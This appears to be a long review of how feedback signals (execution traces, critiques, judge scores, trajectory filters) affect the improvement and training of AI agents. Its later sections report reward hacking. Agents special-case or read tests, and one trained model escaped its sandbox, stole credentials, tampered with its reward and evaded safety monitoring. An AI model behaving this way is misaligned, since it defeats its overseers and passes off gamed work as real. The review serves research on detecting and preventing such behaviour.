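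One evaluation in the most demanding setting can produce 10 million tokens of records. The proposer reads only part of this, using ordinary command-line tools to search the files, and it opened a median of 82 files per round. This may be why raw traces worked so well, since the proposer could look for evidence of a specific failure.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports a similar comparison, also on text classification. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores, 34.9% with added summaries and 57.0% with full traces. These figures are hard to interpret and add little independent support to the result in *Meta-Harness*. Two of them are within 0.3 points of the best accuracies in *Meta-Harness*, and the third equals its median with summaries. The search set had 50 examples, so accuracy on a single exact-match test would be a multiple of 2%, and none of the three figures is. The paper also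 reports 73.0% elsewhere for the same type of task, well above the best accuracy given here.

Their broader comparison is more informative and much less favourable to traces. Over seven kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and database queries, mean accuracy was 0.539 whether the proposer received traces or a single reward number. On three sets of safety tasks, the mean score was 0.781 with traces and 0.754 without. Even that difference may not be due to the traces, because the single number combined accuracy, safety and token use, so the proposer without traces also lacked the separate scores.

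Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied a very different kind of task in *PyRUA-REAL*, programming a simulated robot. GPT-6-Astra wrote one program for each of four tasks and revised it five times. The researchers then ran each final program 18 times on layouts the model hadn't seen. Mean success was 15.3% when the feedback between revisions was a basic report of the outcome, with the reason for stopping and some timings. Adding the numerical positions of the robot and objects to that report raised mean success to 45.8%. Adding video and joint movements instead of the positions raised it to 54.2%.

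Most of the gain from the numerical positions came from stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object to a target, where successes rose from 4 of 36 to 25 of 36. On a task that required imitating a sequence, neither the basic reports nor the positions produced any successes. Wang and colleagues ran only one session per task and type of feedback, so video's 8-point lead over positions may be due to chance. The positions also included the true locations of objects, which a real robot would have to estimate.

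### When one bit was enough

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. A Claude Opus agent did machine-learning research on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. It edited training code, trained a model and received feedback on the model's performance on validation data the agent couldn't see. The feedback was either a numerical score or a single bit indicating whether the model had beaten the best one so far. Over three runs per dataset with each kind of feedback, the agent did as well with one bit as with scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

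Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements, so the total feedback was only about 24 bits. The first model always counted as an improvement, so the record up to the seventh improvement depended only on which six of the other 49 queries produced the rest. There are about 14 million ways to choose those six.

Such narrow feedback has an advantage of its own, because it leaves little room to tune a model to the quirks of the validation data. Bertran and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With N possible records, n validation examples and a permitted failure probability δ, the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

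√(ln(2N / δ) / 2n).

That comes to 4.7 percentage points for the seventh improvement, with 5,000 validation examples and an overall 5% failure probability divided among the seven improvements.

Bertran and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of *Meta-Harness* once scores and traces are considered separately. Lee and colleagues removed the traces but kept the scores, and accuracy fell sharply. Bertran and colleagues reduced the scores to one bit but let the agent run its own training code, so it could still see error messages and monitor training. In both studies, the agents did well when they could observe what their programs did, and the exact score mattered little.

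The agent's prior knowledge probably matters too. Bertran and colleagues had a model compress the research agent's strategies into prompts of at most 32 tokens, then gave each prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no validation feedback. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A reader who knows the field needs only a few abbreviations for a network's size and training method. If the good solutions are familiar recipes, an agent needs only a few bits to choose among them. A harness that sorts cases into 215 criminal charges has fewer familiar recipes, so the proposer may have to see which charges the model confuses.

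One bit also works best when the differences between candidates are large. A near miss and a complete failure both return "no improvement", so the agent can't tell that the near miss is worth refining. Bertran and colleagues suggest that their agent was often choosing between quite different strategies with large effects. Giving the agent only the one bit, without the training logs, would help separate these explanations. If the logs supply most of the useful information, performance should fall sharply.

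### Critiques distilled from a trace

The summaries in *Meta-Harness* did not help the proposer, but a more careful summary can beat the raw trace. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with paired reruns on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An agent attempts a task once, and several methods turn that same trajectory into feedback. The agent then retries the task in a clean environment with an empty context, so the feedback is all it keeps from the first attempt.

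DENSE's own feedback is a structured critique that Gemini 3 Flash writes without seeing any test result. The model groups the agent's actions into subtasks, and those into larger subtasks. It combines repeated attempts at a subtask into one entry that records what failed, what worked and the supporting output. It marks a problem as resolved only if later output shows that the agent fixed it. The final critique describes finished subtasks briefly and unfinished ones in detail.

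The table shows success rates over three repetitions. The other agents attempted 89 tasks, but DeepSeek attempted 81 because its interface couldn't take images or video.

| Feedback for the second attempt | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 44.6% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| Advice from the task description only | 41.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% | 43.8% |
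| Raw trajectory | 38.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| Analysis of the trajectory in one call | 44.6% | 62.1% | 73.0% | 47.9% |
| DENSE critique | 52.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 50.9% |
| Raw trajectory, reward and test output | 44.9% | 66.7% | 83.9% | 53.9% |

The DENSE critique beat the raw trajectory for all four agents, by 3.4 to 13.9 points. The critique can't contain more information about the first attempt than the trajectory does, so the gain must come from making that information easier to use or from what Gemini adds. The second row shows that general advice from Gemini explains little of the gain. For MiniMax, the raw trajectory was worse than no feedback.

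In one task, the agent had to find a password hidden in a data image and write it to a file. In the first attempt, it found two fragments of the password but kept exploring and never wrote the file. The DENSE critique pointed out both the fragments and the missing file. Given this critique, Kimi checked the fragments, joined them and wrote the file in three tool calls. In the comparison runs with other feedback, Kimi made 25 to 47 calls and left the file missing, even in one run where it had assembled the correct password.

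The comparison may be somewhat unfair to raw trajectories. Liu and colleagues limited all feedback to 200 kibibytes, so any trajectory over that limit lost part of its text, while DENSE could read the whole trajectory before writing its feedback. The proposer in *Meta-Harness* had no such limit because it searched the files itself. This could explain why raw traces did so well in *Meta-Harness* and less well in Liu and colleagues' study.

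The critique's structure may matter as well. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tree of subtasks with a single summary of the whole trajectory, GPT-5.5 solved 72.7% of tasks, about the same as with the raw trajectory. The full critique's 3-point lead over this summary is about eight runs out of 267 and could be chance. The full critique's leads over the raw trajectory for MiniMax and DeepSeek are less likely to be chance.

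Adding the reward and test output to the raw trajectory helped every agent, by 2.9 to 11.6 points. The data-processing inequality allows this gain because the hidden tests provide information that the trajectory doesn't contain. This feedback also gives agents an advantage on the second attempt, since the same tests grade it. The DENSE critique and the test output each improved on the raw trajectory for all four agents, but no condition combined the two.

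A pass-or-fail reward can also teach a model to use traces better. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model read an agent's trajectories and revise the agent's written instructions. Before the model was trained for this job, the agent did worse on a set of tool-use tasks with the model's instructions (66.6% success) than with none (68.8%). The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using the agent's success as the reward. They concentrated on cases in which the same instructions had led to one success and one failure on the same task, and gave the model both trajectories to compare. The agent's success rate with the model's instructions rose to 76.6%, slightly above the 75.3% it reached with instructions from GPT-5.5.

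### Reflection on traces in GEPA

GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses traces to improve a prompt. A model reads the traces from a system running with the current prompt, describes in ordinary language what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt. The surrounding code stays the same.

According to Mukherjee and Tanjim, GEPA then uses scores to keep a pool of prompts that reflects performance on individual tasks, instead of keeping only the prompt with the best average. Suppose prompt P solves tasks 1 and 2 and prompt Q solves only task 3. P has the better average, but Q stays in the pool because it is the best on task 3, and whatever it does right there may be worth building on. GEPA therefore gets more information from the scores than an average would provide, in addition to using the traces.

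The paper that introduced GEPA is subtitled *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*, but Mukherjee and Tanjim compare GEPA with other ways of searching for prompts. One of these, OPRO, gives the model a list of earlier prompts with their scores. GEPA beat OPRO in all ten of their synthetic domains, averaging 0.381 against 0.283 on a measure that combines accuracy, safety and token use. On seven public benchmarks the averages were closer, at 0.304 and 0.271, and OPRO was slightly ahead on both coding benchmarks. The two methods also manage their pools of prompts differently, so GEPA's use of traces may not account for the whole difference.

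In *Meta-Harness*, GEPA had a median accuracy of 32.6% and a best of 40.2%, no better than independent proposals. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA gets about 8,000 tokens of feedback per evaluation. Reflecting on a trace apparently helps less when the proposer gets only a condensed version of it.

### Training on the text of an error message

The feedback in all these experiments changes a prompt or a program. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses it to change the model's weights. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this family of methods, sets out the steps:

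1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns text, such as the trace of a runtime error.
2. The same model, now with that text in its prompt, goes through the attempt again and gives its probabilities for each next token. In this role it is called the self-teacher.
3. Training moves the original model, which hasn't seen the text, towards the self-teacher's probabilities.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) writes the training loss as

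L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where x is the task, y_<t is the attempt up to token t, f is the feedback and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training holds the second distribution fixed, so the self-teacher isn't pulled towards the uninformed model.

Suppose D's agent is choosing a line to edit, and the model gives the wrong line a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. After reading the failing tests, it would give them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL term is 0.58, and training shifts probability towards the right line. At a token where the feedback changes nothing, such as a closing bracket, the term is zero. GRPO with a reward only at the end would give every token in D's attempt the same negative advantage. SDPO thus gets a separate signal for each token without the extra runs that step values require.

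The one-bit limit doesn't apply here, because the feedback reaches the update as text, not only through a single advantage. SDPO can also learn from a group where every attempt failed, if the error messages are informative. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that SDPO can work on a single hard question at the time of use, by repeatedly training on feedback from failed attempts.

In the original experiments, SDPO needed fewer attempts and less time than GRPO on reasoning tasks, and its advantage grew with model size. It can do worse than GRPO on weaker models, probably because the self-teacher depends on the model's ability to understand the feedback. If a model can't work out what an error message implies, reading it will change the probabilities very little or in the wrong direction.

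SDPO also outperformed GRPO when the environment returned only a pass or fail. In that case, a correct solution to the same problem can serve as the feedback, so some of the benefit comes from making better use of successful attempts and doesn't depend on error messages.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from adding execution feedback to SDPO on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code. Success was 26.3% when the self-teacher received compile results, error traces and running times, and 30.4% when it received only a prompt. The feedback runs ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% over three random seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the prompt-only runs did better with every seed. The paper's explanation is that a measured speed-up is already a detailed reward, which leaves less for the text to add. The set-up may also have contributed, because the self-teacher's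 prompt included the outcome of the student's run but not the code that produced it, which would make an error message much harder to interpret.

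## Why a signal that ranks well can still train badly

Most training pipelines still reduce each attempt to a number, such as a test result or a judge's score. Training on that number can work poorly even when it reliably identifies the best attempt.

### Two judges with the same winner

Suppose two judges, X and Y, score the four constructed candidates. The last two columns give the advantages GRPO would compute from their scores.

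| Candidate | In truth | X's score | Y's score | Advantage from X | Advantage from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.13 | +1.09 |
| B | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| C | correct | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.85 | −1.53 |
| D | wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.13 | +0.65 |

Both judges pick A, so they get the same Best@4 score, but X has an AUC of 1 and Y has an AUC of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.65 for training data, X keeps A and C, while Y keeps A and D, so half of Y's training set is wrong. In reinforcement learning, Y would make the model more like D and push it most strongly away from C's correct rewrite.

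Best@N only requires the signal to rank a correct candidate first. Filtering requires that few incorrect trajectories score above the cut-off, but it can still work when correct ones are rejected, as long as enough data remains. Reinforcement learning uses every score, so the signal must rank all the trajectories in the right order, with sensible gaps between their scores.

### How one judge improved training and another wrecked it

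While developing SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues compared two early judges. Selecting attempts with Judge 1 raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and selecting with Judge 2 raised it by almost as much, 4.5 points. When they used the judges as rewards, training with Judge 1 improved the model steadily, but training with Judge 2 became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Judge 1's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of Judge 2's.

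The judges' training data also differed. Both were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but Judge 1's came from several agents and task collections and included two successes for every failure. Judge 2's came from a single collection, apparently only from runs by Claude Sonnet 4, and included four failures for every success. Judge 2's training data may therefore have lacked the kinds of mistakes made by the Qwen model it was rewarding.

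Poor ordering explains the bad training more convincingly than poor calibration does. A judge that gives every attempt 0.5 when half are correct is perfectly calibrated but gives the model nothing to learn from, although Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated judge pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as the true results would. Halving all of X's scores would ruin its calibration but leave every advantage in the table unchanged. The more direct evidence for poor ordering comes from 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, where Judge 2 often gave low scores to correct attempts and high scores to wrong ones.

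Picking a judge by Best@N alone can therefore lead to a bad choice. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a judge trained on four failures per success reached a Best@N of 71.8%, against 71.0% for one trained on two successes per failure. But the first judge had a slightly lower AUC (0.742 against 0.755) and more than twice the calibration error (0.299 against 0.121). Beyond about 25,000 trajectories, more training data did little to improve selection but continued to improve calibration and the separation between correct and wrong attempts.

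Even a judge that ranks attempts perfectly can make training slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that plain policy-gradient training is slow when a judge's scores barely vary across the model's attempts. A judge that gives correct attempts 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49 would cause this problem despite having an AUC of 1. GRPO largely avoids it by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, though that also magnifies small differences that are only noise. How much the scores vary also depends on the model being trained, so the best judge for one model may not be the best for another.

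### Adding a judge's score to the test result

For their main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined tests with the finished SWE-RM judge. With J for the judge's score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

- 1 + J if the attempt passes the tests,
- J if it finishes but fails them,
- J − 0.5 if it doesn't finish.

A passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one, so the judge can reduce the effect of the tests' mistakes but can't reverse it. With the constructed test suite and judge X, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. B's advantage falls from +1 with tests alone to +0.31, and C's rises from −1 to −0.31. Training still reinforces B's hard-coded dates a little, but much less than before.

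The judge has far more influence when every attempt at a task fails. Tests alone then produce no update, but with the combined reward, the judge's scores determine the whole update. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, scores between 0.10 and 0.12 can produce advantages as large as scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Shum and colleagues left out tasks that were too easy or too hard, which should make it less common for every attempt to fail.

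A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with 16 attempts per task using GSPO, a variant of GRPO with the same advantage formula. With the combined reward, the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, against 51.8% with tests alone. With the judge alone, it improved faster at first but finished weaker, probably because the judge's errors mattered more once the easy gains were gone. The table shows the results on four other benchmarks.

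| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, and each reward seems to have had only one training run, so part of the lead could be chance. But the combined reward also led on all four other benchmarks. The judge in the last row is a third model, not Judge 2. It was trained on only 5,000 trajectories and, according to Shum and colleagues, picked winners about as well as the others.

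SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so its judgments aren't independent of them. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had passed, which gets rid of many unfair tests but leaves the lax ones. Random labelling errors may average out over about 100,000 trajectories, but consistent ones won't. If tests regularly accept a certain shortcut, SWE-RM will probably learn to accept it too. The combined reward in effect adds patterns learned from many other tasks' tests to the results of this task's tests.

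### Keeping only successful attempts

Experiments disagree about whether fine-tuning works better on successful attempts alone. Four of them compare training with and without a filter:

- In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 trained on its own attempts, with or without rejection sampling.
- In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge removed failed attempts at web tasks.
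- Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, dropped coding attempts that failed their tests.
- *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) did the same for command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts before filter | Attempts after filter | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agent benchmarks | 1,181 | 1,181 (same size by design) | 0.205 | 0.421 |
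| WebArena | 2,999 | 2,322 | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10,000 | 5,000 | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 264,207 | 83,448 | 12.4% | 5.1% |

The filter discarded more than two-thirds of the data, but that may not explain the result in the last row. One part of the unfiltered set, with 139,841 attempts, also reached 12.4% by itself, so the model didn't need all the data. The other part reached only 6.2%, and the filter may have changed the balance between the two. The filter may also have thrown out many good attempts, because a model wrote the tests and there were no known correct solutions to check them against.

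Other results are closer to neutral. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), keeping only successful attempts changed accuracy on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by +1.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to +4.0. Accuracy on HotpotQA questions was slightly lower.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) uses no tests. A model first changes some code and describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description. The score is the share of lines in the first patch that reappear in the second. Training on up to 7,400 attempts gave similar results with minimum scores from 0 to 1. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066) in about a dozen training runs, so a real effect remains possible. Shen and colleagues suggest that even an incorrect attempt can teach a student model to navigate a repository and turn an intention into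 an edit.

### Filtering by how the agent worked

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome filter, a behaviour filter and both together. The agents try to improve a small language model by training it. The outcome filter keeps attempts whose final model improved measurably. The behaviour filter removes attempts in which the agent repeatedly changed the training recipe without looking at failures, or left the end-of-text setting wrong, so that the trained model didn't stop writing when it should have.

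A 35-billion-parameter student scored 5.8 before fine-tuning, 26.1 after training with the outcome filter, 30.7 with the behaviour filter and 53.3 with both. More than half of the rise from 30.7 to 53.3 came from one function-calling benchmark, where the score rose from 46 to 95. Gao and colleagues didn't train a student on unfiltered trajectories for comparison. They report that 1,240 training trajectories passed both filters but don't give the sizes of the two single-filter sets, so the exact gain is uncertain. The outcome filter also removed most attempts at hard mathematics tasks, because they rarely produced an improvement, and the student trained with both filters then scored zero on competition mathematics.

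Other pipelines use judges to remove similar behaviour. The judge in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) rejects attempts in which the agent repeats a failing command, invents results or gives up at the first error. *WebWatcher* (2025) first requires a correct answer, then has GPT-4o discard attempts with contradictions or unjustified tool calls, and finally drops any with fewer than three tool calls. This is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In *BrowserForge* (2026), combining a judge with a rule that required a valid final action worked better than using either alone.

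Simple trace features can help too, but they don't transfer reliably. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters, each with 10,000 attempts. Dropping attempts with fewer than five turns gave an average score of 19.9% over three benchmarks, compared with 18.4% for dropping those that timed out and 17.1% for dropping those by sub-agents. The advantage of longer attempts remained when the training sets had the same number of tokens. Shen and colleagues found that removing patches of more than 40 lines helped a student specialise in Django or SymPy, but not in the documentation tool Sphinx, and made no difference on general coding data.

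Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, scored coding attempts on four trace features. The most informative was how rarely the agent repeated an action after an error. Han measured how well a 7-billion-parameter student predicted held-out attempts, because the student would have solved almost no tasks itself. With 500 training attempts, selecting those that passed tests or had high trace scores gave no clear advantage over choosing at random. With 2,000, training on the highest-scoring attempts reduced the prediction loss by 3.6%.

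However, Han used the same trace score to choose the held-out attempts for that comparison. On randomly chosen attempts, the loss was 0.3943 with the filter and 0.3939 without it. The filter apparently taught the student to imitate high-scoring attempts, which may or may not make it a better agent.

The best filter can also depend on the student. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) compared two ways of keeping 70% of attempts, both based on the student's own predictions. On one benchmark, PawBench, the simpler method, which uses the likelihood the student gives each attempt, worked better for a 9-billion-parameter student, while the other method worked better for two larger students. A judge that rates attempts without regard to the student would not account for this difference.

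### Using the failed attempts

Discarding failed trajectories can remove the most instructive moments. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs show how to diagnose a problem and recover from it. Discarding failures also leaves no examples for tasks where every attempt failed, so *FailForge* (2026) turns those tasks into extra training data.

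Slinko and colleagues tried keeping the failed attempts but not their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step without knowing the test result. The student could still read the steps marked harmful, but training didn't teach it to produce them, so it could learn from the recovery without copying the mistake. Adding 5,000 failed attempts to 5,000 passing ones gave these success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

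| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Passing attempts only | 30.9% |
| Passing and failed attempts | 28.5% |
| Passing and failed attempts, with harmful steps in the failed ones masked | 32.2% |

The 1.3-point gain over training on passing attempts alone has a confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3, but retraining with a different random seed can change a result by about a point. A separate comparison, which used only failed attempts and did repeat the training, found that masking improved the result by 1.1 points.

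On a hand-labelled sample, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful. These errors may be why masking steps in the passing attempts as well lowered the result to 29.4%.

Training on failed attempts alone, with nothing masked, raised the score from 7.0% for the untrained model to 28.5%, about nine-tenths of the gain from training on passing attempts. Much of what a weak student learns from fine-tuning seems to be how to work as an agent at all, which failed attempts can also teach. Han's model, for instance, wrote reports before fine-tuning, but after 500 examples it started to begin its attempts as an agent would. This would also explain why some outcome filters make little difference.

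### Bad habits in a clean training set

A few false acceptances can matter more if they all teach the same shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives models arithmetic puzzles and lets them tamper with the tests. With the total amount of fine-tuning data held fixed, the share of tampering examples determined how soon and how often models cheated in later reinforcement learning. Even a 1% share had an effect.

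Removing every attempt that cheats may not be enough, because the student also learns from the reasoning in the attempts that remain. That reasoning can be valuable. When Shen and colleagues removed it from their training data, the success rate fell from 41% to 23%. But the reasoning can also contain habits that a check of the final code won't find.

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used a prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini to special-case faulty tests, kept only solutions that didn't do so, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o nevertheless began to special-case tests more often. GPT-4.1, which did so frequently to begin with, did so less, but still more than after training with the original prompt left in. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the group checked many of them by hand. About half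 of the reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The filter had removed the cheating but kept the thoughts about it.

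## What happens when agents are optimised against a signal

That filter made almost no mistakes, but most verifiers make some, and these matter more as a harness samples more attempts or a model trains for longer.

### Sampling until something passes

The mildest form of optimisation involves no training. A harness draws attempts until one passes a check, then submits it. If the check accepts correct attempts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the model solves the task with probability p, the submitted attempt is correct with probability

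pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This fraction also gave the share of correct examples in filtered training data, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an accepted attempt is correct 69% of the time when p = 0.2, but only 16% of the time when p = 0.02.

A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4 when p = 0.2, but only from 1:49 to 9:49 when p = 0.02. For a pass on the harder task to give 90% confidence that the attempt is correct, t/f would have to be 441, so the check could accept only about one in 500 wrong attempts.

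More attempts do make it likelier that the harness has something to submit. On the harder task:

| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | Submits a correct attempt | Submits a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 11.0% | 59.9% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 15.5% | 84.3% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled solutions to short Python exercises. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and judged correctness by a much larger set of tests. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited sampling, some models would have been less accurate than a single GPT-4o attempt.

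They also worked out when the harness should stop making new attempts. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, meaning the model solves them 87% of the time, and the rest are hard, meaning it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt has a 56% chance of being correct and passing, and an 11% chance of being wrong but passing. If it fails, the task is probably hard, so these chances become 26% and 19% for the second attempt. After two failures, they are 15% and 21% for the third. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the harness should therefore stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If a wrong submission is no worse than none, more attempts never hurt, but they eventually stop helping.

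Gains also level off in newer coding agents as the number of attempts grows. The combined verifier of Jain and colleagues gained only 1.6 points when the number of attempts rose from 16 to 26. This is consistent with a ceiling, but it would also happen if the extra attempts rarely solved anything new.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every attempt at a task has the same t and f. But a test suite usually either always catches a given mistake or never does, so f is the share of wrong attempts whose mistakes the tests miss, and it varies a lot between tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that poorly tested tasks drove most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 tasks in one benchmark, more than one in ten passing solutions were wrong. When f is zero, as with a sound proof checker and a correct formal statement, there is no ceiling below 100%.

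A continuous score removes the fixed ceiling, because the harness submits the top scorer instead of a random passing attempt. Drawing more attempts then works like raising the cut-off. Success keeps rising if nearly all of the very highest scores go to correct attempts, but can fall otherwise. Suppose one attempt in 200 is wrong but scores higher than any correct attempt can. A judge choosing from 4 attempts picks one of these 2% of the time, rising to 39% with 100 attempts and 92% with 500. If half of all attempts are correct, these high-scoring errors lower the judge's AUC by at most 0.01. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly traces over-optimisation in training to errors among the highest scores, where a reward has to separate excellent answers from merely great ones.

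### Training in environments with loopholes

Sampling does not change f, but training can raise it. Random verifier errors mostly weaken the reward, whereas a loophole is an error that a model can learn to cause. Reward hacking means using a loophole to satisfy the signal without doing the intended task.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to exploit them, and its behaviour also changed elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own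 reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring.

The model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. OpenAI calls this pattern reward-seeking, meaning that the model conditions its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Comparing the model only with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of the loopholes from that of so much extra reinforcement learning. A model trained for equally long in environments with the loopholes fixed would be a better control.

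Agents trained against a signal with loopholes don't always learn to exploit them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes early reinforcement learning runs, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that produced no reward hacking. Training can't reward an exploit the model never tries, so small models may need help finding one.

Imitation can also spread reward hacking. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models fine-tuned on minor hacks became more willing to hack when doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. It adds that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed to this.

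### How often finished agents take a shortcut

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured hacking without a judge. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and installed a program that recorded any access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the solution or the tests.

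| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

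The first row probably overstates cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should stay out, but the note's published text only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The second row is more informative, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. All the rates count only the planted shortcut.

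Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Training on such tasks would therefore produce few correct attempts to reward and more hacked ones.

Hacking rates depend heavily on the test. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in one and at most 2% of the tasks in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks.

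The security company Gray Swan published more recent cheating rates on 1 December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. The highest rates were 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

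How often models cheat seems to depend more on training than on ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with sharp differences between styles of post-training. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates for five models at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with no clear link to capability. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

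### Hidden tests and stronger tests

Hiding the tests removes the shortcut that Roth and colleagues planted. It also helps against special-casing like B's, because an agent can't hard-code test dates it hasn't seen.

But an agent can often pass a weak test without seeing the test's code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, in which three strong models tried to pass each task's test without seeing its code or solving the task. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A judge decided which passes were hacks, and a manual review of the first 49 tasks judged to be hacked found no mistakes. Because the models were prompted to look for shortcuts, the 22% measures how many tasks have a usable loophole, not how often an ordinary agent would use one.

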